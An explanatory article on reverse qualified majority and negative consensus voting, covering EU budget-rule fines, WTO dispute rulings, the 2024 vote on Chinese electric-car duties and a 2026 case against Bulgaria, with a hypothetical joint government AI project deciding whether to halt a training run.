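# Reverse qualified majority and negative consensus: decisions that take effect unless states block them

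## What happens to a proposal when states do not agree

Reverse qualified majority and negative consensus are voting rules under which a proposal takes effect unless enough states vote to reject it, so it can take effect even when states do not agree. The European Union uses reverse qualified majority for penalties against governments that break its budget rules. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses negative consensus to adopt rulings in trade disputes.

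That situation could easily arise in a joint AI project, meaning a programme owned or overseen by several governments to develop the most capable AI models. Suppose such a project has ten member governments and a technical body that monitors its training runs, the weeks or months of computing that produce a model. One Friday the technical body sends the governments a halt recommendation, which is a finding that the current run should stop. Three governments agree, two disagree, and five have not formed a view. Does the run continue over the weekend?

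If states take no valid decision on a proposal, the default outcome applies. Under most voting rules, the default is that nothing changes, so a treaty stays in force as it is when states don't agree to amend it. If the proposal is to stop a training run, the run continues, and a government that wants it to finish only has to delay the decision.

### Rules that need states to act

In the Council of the EU, where ministers of the 27 member states meet, a simple majority is more than half of all member states, not just of those voting, as EU Monitor's *Council decides by simple majority* explains. Fourteen governments must therefore vote yes even if only sixteen attend.

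A qualified majority is a voting threshold above one half. In the EU, the Council defines it as at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) voting in favour, with those states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. At least four states must oppose a proposal to block it, however populous they are.

Under positive consensus, a body takes a decision only if no member present formally objects. This definition is in a footnote to the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, the treaty text that governs its dispute system. Nobody has to vote yes, but a single objection blocks the decision, even one that has little to do with the proposal. *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025) describes a case from February 2024, when 126 of the WTO's 166 members asked to add to WTO law an investment agreement that would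 have bound only the states that joined it. India blocked the request because it opposes negotiations that not all members have approved. The request failed again at six more meetings over the following year.

Van den Bossche, a former chair of the WTO's appeal court, regards this as abuse of the practice, but he also explains why members keep it. Consensus gives small states an equal voice, and a government is unlikely to comply with a majority decision that goes against its vital interests. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a research note written partly with a joint AI project in mind, describes a similar trade-off. States readily join organisations that require unanimity, but then struggle to reach decisions. Majority voting is quick, but states that expect to lose votes stay out. The note is rough by its own description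 and relies on conversations with language models, so its details should be treated with caution, though the trade-off comes from published scholarship. It also cites a study of about 300 organisations in which security-related bodies were more likely than others to require unanimity. If governments treat advanced AI as a security matter, they may well start from a rule under which one reluctant member can keep the run going.

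### Reversed rules and their arithmetic

Under a reverse qualified majority, a proposal counts as adopted unless a qualified majority votes to reject it. Under negative consensus, also called reverse consensus, the body takes the decision unless every member present agrees not to. The WTO says in a brochure on its dispute system that this rule keeps the parties' political weight from affecting the result. Adoption at the WTO is quasi-automatic. States can still legally block it, but they are very unlikely to do so because the government that won the case would have to agree to discard its victory.

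A little arithmetic shows how much support a proposal needs under a reversed rule. Take a body of n members with one vote each, in which rejection takes r votes. If s members decline to vote for rejection, at most n − s can vote for it, and the proposal survives as long as n − s is smaller than r. The smallest s that meets this condition is

s = n − r + 1.

The supporting minority is the smallest number of states that can ensure a proposal takes effect by not voting to reject it. With ten members and seven votes needed to reject, the supporting minority is four, since the other six fall one vote short. With six votes needed to reject, it is five. Under negative consensus, every member must vote to reject (r = n), so one state is enough.

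The same formula gives the blocking minority under an ordinary rule if r is the number of votes needed to adopt. A higher threshold therefore makes a proposal harder to pass under an ordinary rule but harder to stop under a reverse rule.

The table applies five rules to a ten-member body with equal votes, all members present, and a qualified majority of seven.

| Rule | Who must act to adopt | Who can stop the proposal | If nobody votes or speaks |
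|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Six vote yes | Any five, by not voting yes | It fails |
| Qualified majority | Seven vote yes | Any four, by not voting yes | It fails |
| Positive consensus | Nobody, once the proposal is before a meeting | Any one, by objecting | It passes |
| Reverse qualified majority | Nobody | Seven, by voting to reject | It passes |
| Negative consensus | Nobody | All ten, by agreeing to reject | It passes |

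On the Friday of the example, three governments favour the halt, two oppose it and five are undecided. The run continues under simple majority and qualified majority, because three votes are too few, and under positive consensus, because two governments object. The halt takes effect under reverse qualified majority, because its opponents have only two of the seven votes they need to block it, and also under negative consensus.

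### Abstention and absence

The five undecided governments affect the outcome even if they do nothing. Under an ordinary qualified majority, an abstention counts as a vote against, as the Council of the EU notes, because it gives supporters one fewer vote towards the threshold. Under a reverse qualified majority, opponents must reach the threshold, so an abstention helps the proposal. Absence has the same effect as abstention wherever the threshold is a share of all members.

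Silence has a different effect under consensus rules, which depend on objections. The WTO's footnote defines consensus as the absence of a formal objection from any member present. A silent member therefore lets a proposal through under positive consensus, but lets the rejection through under negative consensus once someone has proposed to reject. One state can save a ruling, but only if its delegate is present and objects to the rejection.

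When the Council decides by unanimity, an abstention does not prevent adoption, as Eurofound, an EU agency, points out. When an EU committee votes in writing, a government that does not reply by the deadline counts as having agreed, but one that explicitly abstains does not. Treaty drafters therefore need to state what silence, abstention and absence each mean, because the words "by qualified majority" or "by consensus" alone leave this unclear.

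### The vote on Chinese electric cars

A vote on 4 October 2024 shows how much abstentions can matter. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had concluded that China unfairly subsidised its electric cars, and it proposed import duties of up to 35.3% on top of the existing 10%. In a committee of member-state representatives, ten states voted in favour, five voted against and twelve abstained. The official result was not public, so these figures come from diplomats, but *EU countries split over duties on Chinese e-cars* (Torbidoni, 2024), which lists the countries, and an AFP report carried by Fortune (2024) give the same count.

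Euronews' *EU approves steep tariffs on Chinese EVs, despite lack of majority* adds the population shares: 45.99% for the states in favour, 31.36% for those abstaining and 22.65% for those against. An ordinary qualified majority would have required fifteen states with 65% of the population, so the duties would have failed both tests with ten states and 46%. They went ahead because the opponents also lacked a qualified majority, by an even wider margin.

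The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets the rules for how committees of member states supervise the Commission when it puts EU laws into effect. If a qualified majority of the committee favours a draft, the Commission must adopt it. If a qualified majority opposes the draft, the Commission must not adopt it, but can amend it or take it to an appeal committee. If neither side reaches a qualified majority, the committee has delivered "no opinion" and the Commission may adopt the draft.

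For anti-subsidy duties, if there is no opinion but a simple majority of the states (14 of 27) opposes the draft, the Commission must consult the governments and go to the appeal committee. There, too, only a qualified majority can reject the draft. If nine of the twelve abstaining states had joined the five opponents, they would have forced this extra step, which could have taken up to two months.

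They could not have defeated the duties. If all twelve had voted no, seventeen states would have opposed the draft, but those states represented only 54.01% of the population. They would still have needed to win over supporters of the duties representing another 11% of the population.

Szczudlik (2024), in *In Landmark Decision, EU to Impose Definitive Tariffs on Chinese EVs*, calls this a reverse qualified majority and notes that abstentions in practice worked as votes in favour. The term fits the voting threshold but is slightly imprecise about what happens when the threshold isn't met. Under a full reverse qualified majority, a proposal counts as adopted unless a qualified majority opposes it. Here the Commission was allowed to adopt the draft but could still have dropped or changed it. It said it would keep negotiating with Beijing in the meantime.

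The abstentions could also be read in more than one way. The Commission saw the vote as "the necessary support" for the duties. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, suggested that the abstaining states might have been encouraging further negotiation. Slovak diplomats told Torbidoni's outlet that governments feared Chinese retaliation. Abstaining suited a government with that fear, because the duties could go ahead without its vote. A government in a joint AI project might likewise accept a halt that it would not want to vote for in public.

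The EU makes an exception to this default for drafts on taxation, financial services or the health and safety of humans, animals or plants. If the committee gives no opinion on such a draft, the Commission cannot adopt it at the first stage. It must amend the draft or go to the appeal committee, where a second deadlock usually leaves it free to adopt. The exception covers drafts that permit something risky as well as drafts that forbid it. Adopting the draft is the cautious result when it is a ban, but not when it is a permit. The exception therefore does not necessarily count against a reversed rule for an AI halt, even though a halt looks most like a safety measure.

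### Default, threshold and interim effect

The default outcome, the rejection threshold and the interim effect can each change without the others, though they are easily confused. The interim effect is the binding force of a measure during the objection window, the time states have to reject it.

At Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites, a proposal without enough votes failed, but the threshold fell over time. By Forethought's account, important decisions at first needed the votes of the United States plus another 12.5%, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra share fell to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without any European support. This made delay less useful to opponents.

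Under the EU's committee regulation, the Commission ordinarily waits for the committee before it adopts a measure. Where the underlying law allows it on urgent grounds, the Commission can instead adopt a measure that applies immediately, normally for no more than six months. It must then submit the measure to the committee within 14 days, and if a qualified majority opposes it, the Commission must repeal it at once. Opponents need the same votes as in the ordinary procedure, but the measure applies in the meantime. Provisional anti-subsidy duties follow this urgent procedure.

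A reversed default decides whether an AI halt lasts if governments remain divided, but it does not by itself make the halt fast. Suppose the ten governments have 30 days to reject a halt recommendation, and the halt has no effect in the meantime. The run continues for up to 30 days even if no government objects, and it may finish in that time. If the halt instead binds at once but lapses after 30 days unless seven governments confirm it, the run stops immediately, even though the vote has an ordinary default.

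### The parts of a reversed rule

Any rule of this kind needs a proposer, the body whose proposal or report starts the procedure. The reversal gives the proposer more power, because its text stands unless the states can assemble a large majority against it. A government that likes only half of the text has little leverage to change the rest. Seikel (2016) argues that the apparently technical switch to reversed voting in EU budget procedures shifted the balance between the Commission and the member states. The legal basis can also be contested. *The Reverse Majority Voting under the 'Six Pack'*, a law-journal article, examines whether the switch, which a package of laws called the Six Pack introduced, is compatible with the EU's treaties.

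The rejection threshold needs to specify what share of votes is required and whether that share is of all members or only of those present. In a ten-member body, seven-tenths of all members is always seven votes, but seven-tenths of those present can be fewer when some members are absent.

The rules must set how long states have to object, when that period starts and who must hold the vote. EU committees normally get at least 14 days between receiving a draft and meeting on it, though the chair, who comes from the Commission, can shorten this in justified cases. WTO members have 30 days to reject an appeal ruling, and the rules require a meeting if none is already scheduled in that time.

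The effect clause specifies when the measure becomes binding and whether it does so automatically or, as with the car duties, only if the proposer chooses to go ahead.

The last stage is review, which is how a measure ends or changes after it has taken effect. The EU's urgent measures end when they are repealed or expire. A halt to a training run would need a clause on restarting, and the voting threshold in that clause matters as much as the one for rejection. If a restart requires seven votes out of ten, any four governments can keep the halt in place indefinitely.

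## How the reverse qualified majority works in EU fiscal law

During the euro area's debt crisis, the EU introduced reverse qualified majority voting on budget penalties in the Six-Pack, a set of five regulations and one directive from November 2011. The package tightened the Stability and Growth Pact, the EU's rules on government borrowing. The Pact has a preventive part, which steers governments towards sound budgets, and a corrective part, the excessive deficit procedure, for governments that already borrow too much. The procedure can begin when a government's annual deficit exceeds 3% of GDP, or when its debt exceeds 60% of GDP and isn't falling fast enough. Article 126 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union ("the Treaty") sets out the steps.

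The rule on fines is in *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2011), which applies only to states that use the euro. According to its preamble, the vote is reversed because "the role of the Council should be limited" in decisions on sanctions.

### From finding to fine

A fine comes late in the procedure. The European Parliament's *Excessive deficit procedure* (2024) summarises the current rules and gives the usual timetable. The Commission reports on a government's finances, and a committee of senior officials gives an opinion within two weeks. The Council then decides, normally within four months, whether the deficit is excessive. If it is, the Council tells the government what to correct and gives it up to six months to take effective action, or three months in a serious case.

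If the government does too little, the Commission can ask the Council for a formal finding under Article 126(8) of the Treaty that the state has taken no effective action. That finding triggers Article 6 of Regulation 1173/2011, which works as follows:

1. Within 20 days of the finding, the Commission must recommend a fine of 0.2% of the state's GDP in the preceding year.
2. The Council has 10 days to reject the recommendation by a qualified majority. This objection window opens when the Commission adopts its recommendation, not when the governments receive it.
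3. If no qualified majority votes to reject in that time, the fine counts as adopted. The Council doesn't have to meet.

If the Council makes its finding on 1 June, the Commission must act by 21 June, and the fine takes effect by 1 July. Opponents have only ten days after the Commission acts to block the fine. EU finance ministers normally meet only about once a month, so opponents may need to arrange an extra meeting or a written vote as well as find the votes.

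The Commission can recommend that the Council reduce or cancel the fine, as it did for Spain and Portugal in 2016. It can do this if the state sends it a reasoned request within 10 days of the finding, or without a request if economic circumstances are exceptional. The reversed vote protects the Commission's recommendation whether it is lenient or harsh.

The Council can also amend the recommendation by a qualified majority and adopt the amended version. Governments that only want to halve the fine therefore need as many votes as governments that want to reject it. The Regulation sets no separate deadline for amendments, but in practice the Council has to make them within the same ten days, because the original fine counts as adopted after that.

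Articles 4 and 5 applied the same deadlines and reversed vote to two deposits, also of 0.2% of GDP. Under Article 4, a government that failed to act on a warning in the preventive part had to lodge an interest-bearing deposit with the Commission. If the Council later found an excessive deficit, the deposit stopped earning interest under Article 5. A government could also have to lodge an interest-free deposit directly if the Commission identified particularly serious non-compliance. If the Council then found that the government had not taken effective action, the deposit became the fine. A government that went through every stage would have paid in roughly 0.2% of GDP in total.

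### The ordinary vote that comes first

Article 6 applies the reverse qualified majority only to the vote on the fine. The finding that starts the 20-day period still needs a qualified majority in favour, so a government that wants to protect another member state has its best chance at that vote. If the finding is not adopted, the Commission has no basis for recommending a fine, and no vote on the fine takes place.

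The Treaty also sets a different threshold for that finding: 55% of the voting states, representing 65% of their population. For the fine, Regulation 1173/2011 uses 72% of states and the same 65% of population. In both votes, only euro states take part, and the vote of the state concerned doesn't count. The table shows the resulting numbers for the current euro area, where 20 of the 21 members vote.

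| Decision on a euro state | States needed, with 65% of the population | If the Council does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit is excessive, Article 126(6) | 11 in favour | No finding |
| No effective action, Article 126(8) | 11 in favour | No finding, so no fine under Article 6 |
| Fine under Article 6 of Regulation 1173/2011 | 15 against | The fine takes effect |
| Fine for misreporting statistics, Article 8 of the same Regulation | 15 in favour | No fine |
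| Later fine under Article 126(11) | 11 in favour | No fine |

Regulation 1173/2011 also allows a fine of up to 0.2% of GDP for a government that misreports its deficit or debt, deliberately or through serious negligence. The same states vote on this fine as on the fine for an uncorrected deficit, and the threshold is the same, but the misreporting fine needs a qualified majority to approve it, whereas the deficit fine stands unless a qualified majority rejects it. Six governments that abstain can therefore block a fine for misreporting or keep a deficit fine in place.

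For a joint AI project, which vote is reversed matters as much as the threshold. If governments must first agree by ordinary vote that a training run is dangerous, those who want it to continue will contest that finding, and a reversed vote on the halt itself would come too late to help. The EU procedure, which gives a government up to six months to act, would also be too slow to stop a run that lasts weeks.

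### Attempts to reverse the earlier steps

In the preventive part of the Six-Pack, the EU applied a reversed vote at an earlier stage, to the finding that a government had failed to act. The Council first voted on the finding in the ordinary way. If it did not adopt the finding and the failure continued, the Commission could recommend it again after a month. The finding then counted as adopted unless a simple majority of the Council rejected it within 10 days. This reversal was weaker than the one for fines.

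The procedure for economic imbalances, such as housing bubbles and large external deficits, goes further. Regulation 1176/2011 sets out the procedure, and Regulation 1174/2011 adds penalties for euro states. The Council opens the procedure by ordinary vote and asks the state for a plan to correct the imbalance. If the Commission later concludes that the state has not carried out the agreed measures, it recommends a finding of non-compliance. This finding counts as adopted unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it within 10 days. The state concerned can ask the Council to meet and vote within that time.

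One finding of non-compliance can lead to an interest-bearing deposit of 0.1% of GDP, and a second in a row to a yearly fine of the same size. Each penalty goes to a separate reverse qualified majority vote. Once an imbalance procedure is open, therefore, the Commission's supporters do not need to win an ordinary vote on whether the state has complied. The Six-Pack did not extend the reversed vote to decisions under Article 126(8), because the Treaty itself sets the voting rule there.

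Governments tried to close that gap with a promise. In 2012, 25 of the EU's then 27 members signed a separate treaty that includes the Fiscal Compact, a set of commitments on balanced budgets. Under Article 7 of the Compact, euro governments promise to support the Commission's proposals and recommendations when it considers that a euro state has breached the deficit limit. They do not have to do so if a qualified majority of those governments, excluding the state concerned, opposes the decision.

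If five of the 20 voting governments disagree with a proposed finding under Article 126(8), the Treaty alone allows them to vote no and persuade others to do the same. Under the Compact, however, they have promised to vote yes, because five is far short of a qualified majority. If they all keep that promise, the ordinary vote produces the same result as a reversed one.

The promise is weaker than Article 6. It covers breaches of the deficit limit but not of the debt limit, and it does not change how the Council counts votes, so a government that breaks it still casts a valid vote against the finding. The Compact gives the EU's Court of Justice power to check whether states have put the balanced-budget rule into national law, but no similar power over how they vote in the Council. Under Article 6, a fine can take effect unless a qualified majority in the Council rejects it, so it does not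 depend on any government keeping a promise.

### A fine on Bulgaria

Suppose the Council has found that Bulgaria, which adopted the euro in January 2026, took no effective action, and the Commission recommends a fine. Under Article 12 of Regulation 1173/2011, the other 20 euro states vote. The article uses the definition of a qualified majority in Article 238(3)(b) of the Treaty: at least 72% of the voting states, representing at least 65% of their population.

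Since 72% of 20 is 14.4, fifteen states must vote to reject the fine. The formula for the supporting minority gives

s = 20 − 15 + 1 = 6.

Any six states, however small, can therefore uphold the fine by not voting against it. Malta, Luxembourg, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia and Slovenia could together do so with about 2% of the voting states' population.

The population condition gives large states another way to stop opponents from blocking the fine. Opponents need states with at least 65% of the population, so they fail if the states that don't join them have more than 35%. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put the populations at the start of 2025 at about 83.6 million for Germany, 68.6 million for France, 58.9 million for Italy and 49.1 million for Spain. The 20 voting states had about 351 million people together, so a group of states with just over 123 million can keep the fine from being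 blocked.

| Pair of states | Combined population | Share of the 20 voting states | Can keep the fine alive alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and France | 152.2 million | 43% | Yes |
| Germany and Italy | 142.5 million | 41% | Yes |
| Germany and Spain | 132.7 million | 38% | Yes |
| France and Italy | 127.5 million | 36% | Yes |
| France and Spain | 117.7 million | about 33.5% | No |
| Italy and Spain | 108.0 million | 31% | No |

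No state can reach the population threshold alone. France and Spain would need a third state about the size of Finland. Italy and Spain would need the Netherlands if neither Germany nor France joined them. France and Italy have the narrowest margin of any pair that reaches the threshold, at little more than one percentage point, and this could change because the Council updates its official population figures every year.

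The figures also depend on which state faces the fine, because that state does not vote and its population is not counted. If the fine were on France, Bulgaria would vote and France would not. The voting states would then have a total population of about 289 million. Italy and Spain would have 37% of it, enough for the two of them to prevent the fine from being rejected.

If the fine on Bulgaria instead needed 15 votes in favour, the same groups could block it: any six states, or Germany and France.

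Article 238(3)(b) makes the fine harder to reject. The Treaty normally requires the support of 55% of states when the Council acts on a formal Commission proposal and 72% when it doesn't, which makes it harder for the Council to act without a proposal. Article 6 fines start from a recommendation, not a proposal, so the 72% threshold applies, but here states must reach it to stop the Commission. Six states are therefore enough to prevent a rejection. If the threshold were 55%, eleven states could reject the fine, so it would take ten to prevent that.

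Large states also have a strong position in the earlier vote. To adopt the finding against Bulgaria under Article 126(8), the Council needs the support of 11 of the 20 states, together representing 65% of the population. To prevent very few states from blocking a decision, the Treaty requires that at least three withhold their support here. Germany and France could therefore stop the finding with the help of any third state, even Malta. If they let it pass, the two could ensure that the fine followed.

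### The dispute over legality

Lawyers disagree about whether a regulation could introduce this rule. Secondary law, meaning the regulations and directives that EU institutions adopt under the Treaties, must respect the Treaties. Rainer Palmstorfer, in the article on the Six-Pack's voting rule mentioned earlier, argues that secondary law may not reverse a voting rule in the Treaties.

The text of the Treaties gives his argument a solid starting point. Under Article 16(3) of the Treaty on European Union, the Council acts by qualified majority "except where the Treaties provide otherwise", and a regulation is not one of the Treaties. Article 126(11) also requires a qualified majority in favour before the Council can fine a euro state that has ignored a formal notice to reduce its deficit. The Six-Pack fine comes one stage earlier, before any notice, and needs no majority in favour.

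A 2008 judgment on asylum law supports the same conclusion. The Court of Justice annulled parts of a directive in which the Council had given itself a special procedure for later decisions on safe countries. The Court held that an institution may not create its own legal bases in secondary law, whether this makes decisions easier or harder to adopt. A reversed vote on fines makes adoption much easier. The cases differ, though, because the asylum procedure reduced the European Parliament's role in later legislation, while the fiscal rule concerns penalties on individual states.

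Defenders of the rule rely on the Treaty articles on which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU based Regulation 1173/2011. Article 121(6) lets them adopt detailed rules for monitoring national economic policies, and Article 136 allows extra measures to strengthen the surveillance of euro states' budgets. On this reading, the Regulation did not reverse a Treaty vote, because it created the fine as a new penalty and the Treaty contains no vote on it. The preamble describes decisions on sanctions as "an integral follow-up" to measures the Council has already adopted, which fits the idea that the Council makes the political choice in its ordinary vote on the finding.

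An important question is whether the fine is new or is the Article 126(11) fine under another name. The 2011 preamble gives some support to Palmstorfer's side because it sets the amount at 0.2% of GDP to match the fixed part of the Treaty fine, which makes the earlier fine look like an advance payment of the later one. Article 136 also gives the fine's defenders less support than they need, because it requires the Council to follow the relevant procedure in Article 121 or 126, and Article 126 already has a procedure for fines.

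The defence seems stronger for the interest-bearing deposit than for the fine. The deposit followed from monitoring under Article 121, where the Treaty sets no voting rule for penalties that could conflict with the reverse vote. But a critic can reply that Article 121 doesn't mention financial penalties, and that a power to set detailed rules for monitoring may not cover them.

The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the question. A government would have the clearest reason to sue if it had to pay a financial sanction, but the Commission acknowledged in a later review that it had refrained from proposing any. Governments founding a joint AI project could avoid this dispute by writing the reversed vote into the founding treaty, rather than giving the project an ordinary voting rule and trying to reverse it later through internal regulations.

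### What changed after 2024

The EU reformed its budget rules in April 2024 but left Regulation 1173/2011 unchanged. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) explains that the reform was urgent and that the Commission had postponed changes to related laws. The reform abolished the procedure that led to the interest-bearing deposit, so nothing could trigger Article 4 of the regulation any more. Articles 5 and 6 still provided for penalties of 0.2% of GDP, although the reform had cut the later fine under Article 126(11) to at most 0.05% for each six-month period.

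A government could therefore face a larger penalty at the earlier stage than for the first six months of the later one. On 2 October 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment to remove this inconsistency (2025/0311(COD)). It would delete both deposits and keep only the fines for ineffective action and for false statistics.

The proposed Article 6 keeps the reversed vote word for word. The Commission would still have 20 days to recommend a fine, and the fine would still count as adopted unless a qualified majority rejected it within 10 days. The amount would fall to at most 0.02% of GDP, payable every six months.

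Press reports give the penalty as either 0.02% or 0.05% because they are describing two different fines. The 0.02% fine, the only one of the two decided by reverse qualified majority, comes from the amended Regulation 1173/2011 and follows a finding of no effective action. The fine under Article 126(11) can reach 0.05%, and the European Parliament links it to a government's failure to comply with a formal notice.

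For an economy of €100 billion, which is close to Bulgaria's size, the amounts are:

| Penalty | Amount | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Fine in the 2011 text of Regulation 1173/2011 | €200 million, once | Reversed |
| Fine in the proposed amendment | Up to €20 million every six months | Reversed |
| Later fine under Article 126(11) | Up to €50 million every six months | Ordinary |

At the maximum rate, a government would have to pay the new fine for five years to match the old one. The Commission justifies the cut by arguing that smaller penalties are easier to use. In 2022 it told governments that lower amounts would "de-constrain" sanctions, after a review found both the Commission and the Council reluctant to impose them. On this account, the reversed vote was not enough by itself, because it only helps once the Commission is willing to recommend a fine.

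The amendment would also give the Commission less discretion to be lenient. Under the 2011 text, the Commission can recommend reducing or cancelling the fine because of exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the state. The proposed Article 6 drops that paragraph. The words "up to" would still allow a small fine, but there would no longer be an explicit provision for cancelling it.

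The 2011 fine is a single payment. The new version would instead be a series of payments, started by one reversed vote and continuing until the Council concludes that the state has taken effective action. Inaction by the Council would both let the fine begin and keep it running.

Member states kept the reversed vote, the ten-day window and the 0.02% figure in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), its negotiating position of 10 December 2025. The proposal would also stop the fine when the deficit procedure is on hold or when the Commission proposes the later fine under Article 126(11). This treats the two fines as separate penalties, one replacing the other, which slightly helps the legal defence. The proposal again relies on Articles 121(6) and 136, but their repeated use doesn't prove that they are a sound legal basis.

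The European Parliament's economic committee backed the Commission's proposal, according to the Parliament's *Alignment with the EU economic governance framework* (2026). Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 8 June 2026. Bion's *Agreement between European Parliament and EU Council on reform* describes the deal's sanctions as gradual and less severe but "more automatic", which suggests that the deal keeps the reversed vote. Member states' ambassadors were due to consider the compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Regulation amending Regulations (EU) No 1173/2011 and (EU) No 473/2013* (2026), on 24 June.

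The full Parliament appears to have approved the amendment on 6 October 2026, by 450 votes to 135 with 75 abstentions. These figures come from Votemap's *Anpassning av äldre förordningar om EU:s ekonomiska styrning till reformen från 2024*, a Swedish summary on a website that uses AI to write such pages, so they may not be fully reliable. The Council must also adopt the text and the EU must publish it, so the 2011 Regulation, with its reversed vote and 0.2% fine, was very probably still in force on 7 October 2026.

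## What the EU rule has done in practice

The EU adopted reverse voting on fines partly because of a meeting of finance ministers on 25 November 2003. France and Germany had broken the 3% deficit limit. The Commission recommended that the Council find that neither had taken effective action, then give each a formal notice to cut its deficit, the last step before penalties. None of these recommendations won enough votes.

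At the time, a notice needed two-thirds of the euro states' votes. Larger states had more votes, and the state concerned could not vote. In France's case, the other eleven euro states had 60 votes, so a notice needed 40 and 21 were enough to block it. Germany and Italy had 20 between them. Under a reversed vote, France would have needed 40 votes from other states to block the notice, instead of 21.

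The Council then adopted its own conclusions, which put both procedures on hold and recorded commitments by France and Germany to make somewhat smaller cuts than the Commission wanted. The Commission sued, and on 13 July 2004 the Court of Justice annulled the conclusions (case C-27/04) because the Council had suspended the procedures and changed its earlier recommendations without a new recommendation from the Commission. But the Court rejected the Commission's complaint about the failed votes as inadmissible, because a Council that falls short of a majority has taken no decision that the Court could annul.

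Governments could therefore still protect one another by withholding their votes. The 2011 reversal ended this for the fine, but the decisions that failed in 2003 still need an ordinary qualified majority. The Commission would lose again today if the same governments voted the same way instead of keeping their Fiscal Compact promise to support it.

### The cancelled fines of 2016

The Council found in 2013 that Belgium had taken no effective action, but the Commission recommended no fine because most of the period in question came before the new rules. The EU first completed the fine procedure in 2016, against Spain and Portugal. Spain's deficit for 2015 was 5.1% of GDP against a target of 4.2%, and Portugal's was 4.4% against a target of 2.5%.

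On 12 July 2016 the Council found, by ordinary vote, that neither Spain nor Portugal had taken effective action. The Commission then had until 1 August to recommend fines. At the full rate of 0.2% of GDP, Spain would have owed about €2.2 billion and Portugal about €360 million.

On 27 July the Commission recommended cancelling both fines. Both governments had sent reasoned requests, and the Commission also cited the difficult economic environment, the two countries' economic reforms and their commitments to follow the Pact in future. The same day, it proposed new deadlines for correcting the deficits, 2016 for Portugal and 2018 for Spain.

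The Council had ten days to respond. The tenth day was a Saturday, so the EU's general rules on deadlines extended the period to the next working day, Monday 8 August. On that day the Council chose not to reverse the recommendation. Jeroen Dijsselbloem, who chaired the euro area's finance ministers, had called the Commission's decision disappointing, but the ministers could do little about it.

The reversed vote now protected a fine of zero for Spain. The rule was supposed to stop governments from rescuing one another, but it made overruling a lenient Commission just as hard. Governments that wanted Spain to pay would have needed 13 of the 18 euro states that could vote, with 65% of the population, to put a fine back into the text. Any six states could prevent that, as could any two of Germany, France and Italy.

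The same thing could happen in a joint AI project if its technical body found a training run dangerous but recommended letting it continue under closer monitoring. In the ten-member example, governments that wanted a halt would need seven votes to overrule the body.

### Fines for false statistics

The Council imposed only two fines under the same Regulation in its first ten years, both for misreported figures and both by ordinary vote. In July 2015 it fined Spain €18.93 million because the region of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts. In May 2018 it fined Austria €26.82 million over debt data from the state of Salzburg. The Commission had originally recommended €29.8 million for Austria.

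Six governments could have blocked the fine on Spain by abstaining, but they did not. One reason may be that the fine was small, less than 1% of what Spain would have owed a year later for its deficit. False statistics are also easier to condemn than a deficit, because every government relies on the others' figures and few voters would defend misreporting. Spain challenged the fine, and the Court of Justice upheld it in 2017, but the case did not test the reversed vote.

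The statistics fines suggest that governments can reach a majority to penalise another member state without a reversed vote when the facts are settled and the penalty is small. A fine for a deficit is harder to agree on because ministers must also judge another government's spending choices, and they may expect to be judged in the same way later.

### Bulgaria in 2026

On 10 July 2026 the Council opened an excessive deficit procedure against Bulgaria. The Brussels Times reported that the country's deficit was forecast at 4.1% of GDP for 2026 and that it had until 2029 to correct it. Net expenditure, a measure of government spending that leaves out items such as interest payments, could grow by no more than 4.2% in 2026 and 7.7% over 2026 and 2027 together. The government had to present its measures by 15 October.

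The Commission was not satisfied with them. It now expected net expenditure to grow by 10.7% in 2026 and the deficit to reach 5% of GDP. Even with an allowance for defence spending, the overshoot came to 2.3% of GDP, according to EUalive's *Brussels moves to fine Bulgaria over budget blowout months after euro entry* (2026). The draft budget for 2027 would slow spending growth to 2.5%, which is within that year's limit, but spending would still grow by about 13.5% over the two years, more than the 7.7% allowed.

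On 24 November 2026 Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, told the European Parliament that Bulgaria and Hungary were "particularly serious cases of non-compliance". He said that a Council finding under Article 126(8) would trigger a fine on Bulgaria of up to 0.02% of GDP (The Sofia Globe, *Dombrovskis*, 2026). Many news outlets reported in headlines that day that the Commission was proposing a fine. Ionescu (2026), in *Din cauza deficitului bugetar, Bulgaria riscă să bifeze o premieră negativă*, called a fine a potential "negative first" for the euro area.

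In a document of 24 November, the Commission asked the Council to find that Bulgaria had taken no effective action, according to Fakti.bg's *EC requests a sanction of up to €25 million for Bulgaria* (2026). The Commission had not yet recommended a fine, but it must do so within 20 days if the Council agrees.

The vote planned for 11 December is the ordinary one on the finding, and the reversed vote on the fine comes afterwards. Some reports merged the two. Fakti.bg's *EC recommends a fine for Bulgaria over excessive deficit* (2026) said that ministers would decide on the fine on 11 December and that the reversed vote applied. EUalive gave that date in one paragraph and late 2026 or early 2027 in another.

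If ministers adopt the finding on 11 December, the deadlines would be as follows.

| Step | Latest date | Vote in the Council | If the Council does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission recommends a fine | 31 December 2026 | None | Not applicable |
| Council can reject the fine | 11 January 2027 | Reversed | The fine takes effect |
| Council sets a new spending path | 11 February 2027 | Ordinary | No new path |

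The January date assumes that the Commission uses all 20 days. The tenth day after that is a Sunday, so the window would close on the Monday. The February date comes from a speech by Stefan Belchev, a member of parliament for the ruling party, Progressive Bulgaria, as reported in Стандарт's *Прогресивна България" защити увеличението на заплатите и пенсиите в Бюджет 2027* (2026).

The size of the fine depends on which version of the Regulation is in force when the Commission acts. The 0.02% rate comes from the amendment first proposed in 2025, and Belchev expected the amended text to take effect in the second half of December. The text takes effect on the twentieth day after publication, according to the legislative tracker BILL. The EU would therefore have to publish it by 11 December for it to apply on the last day of the Commission's 20-day period.

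If publication were delayed, the 2011 text would still set the fine at 0.2% of GDP, ten times as much, but the Commission could recommend a reduction, as it did in 2016.

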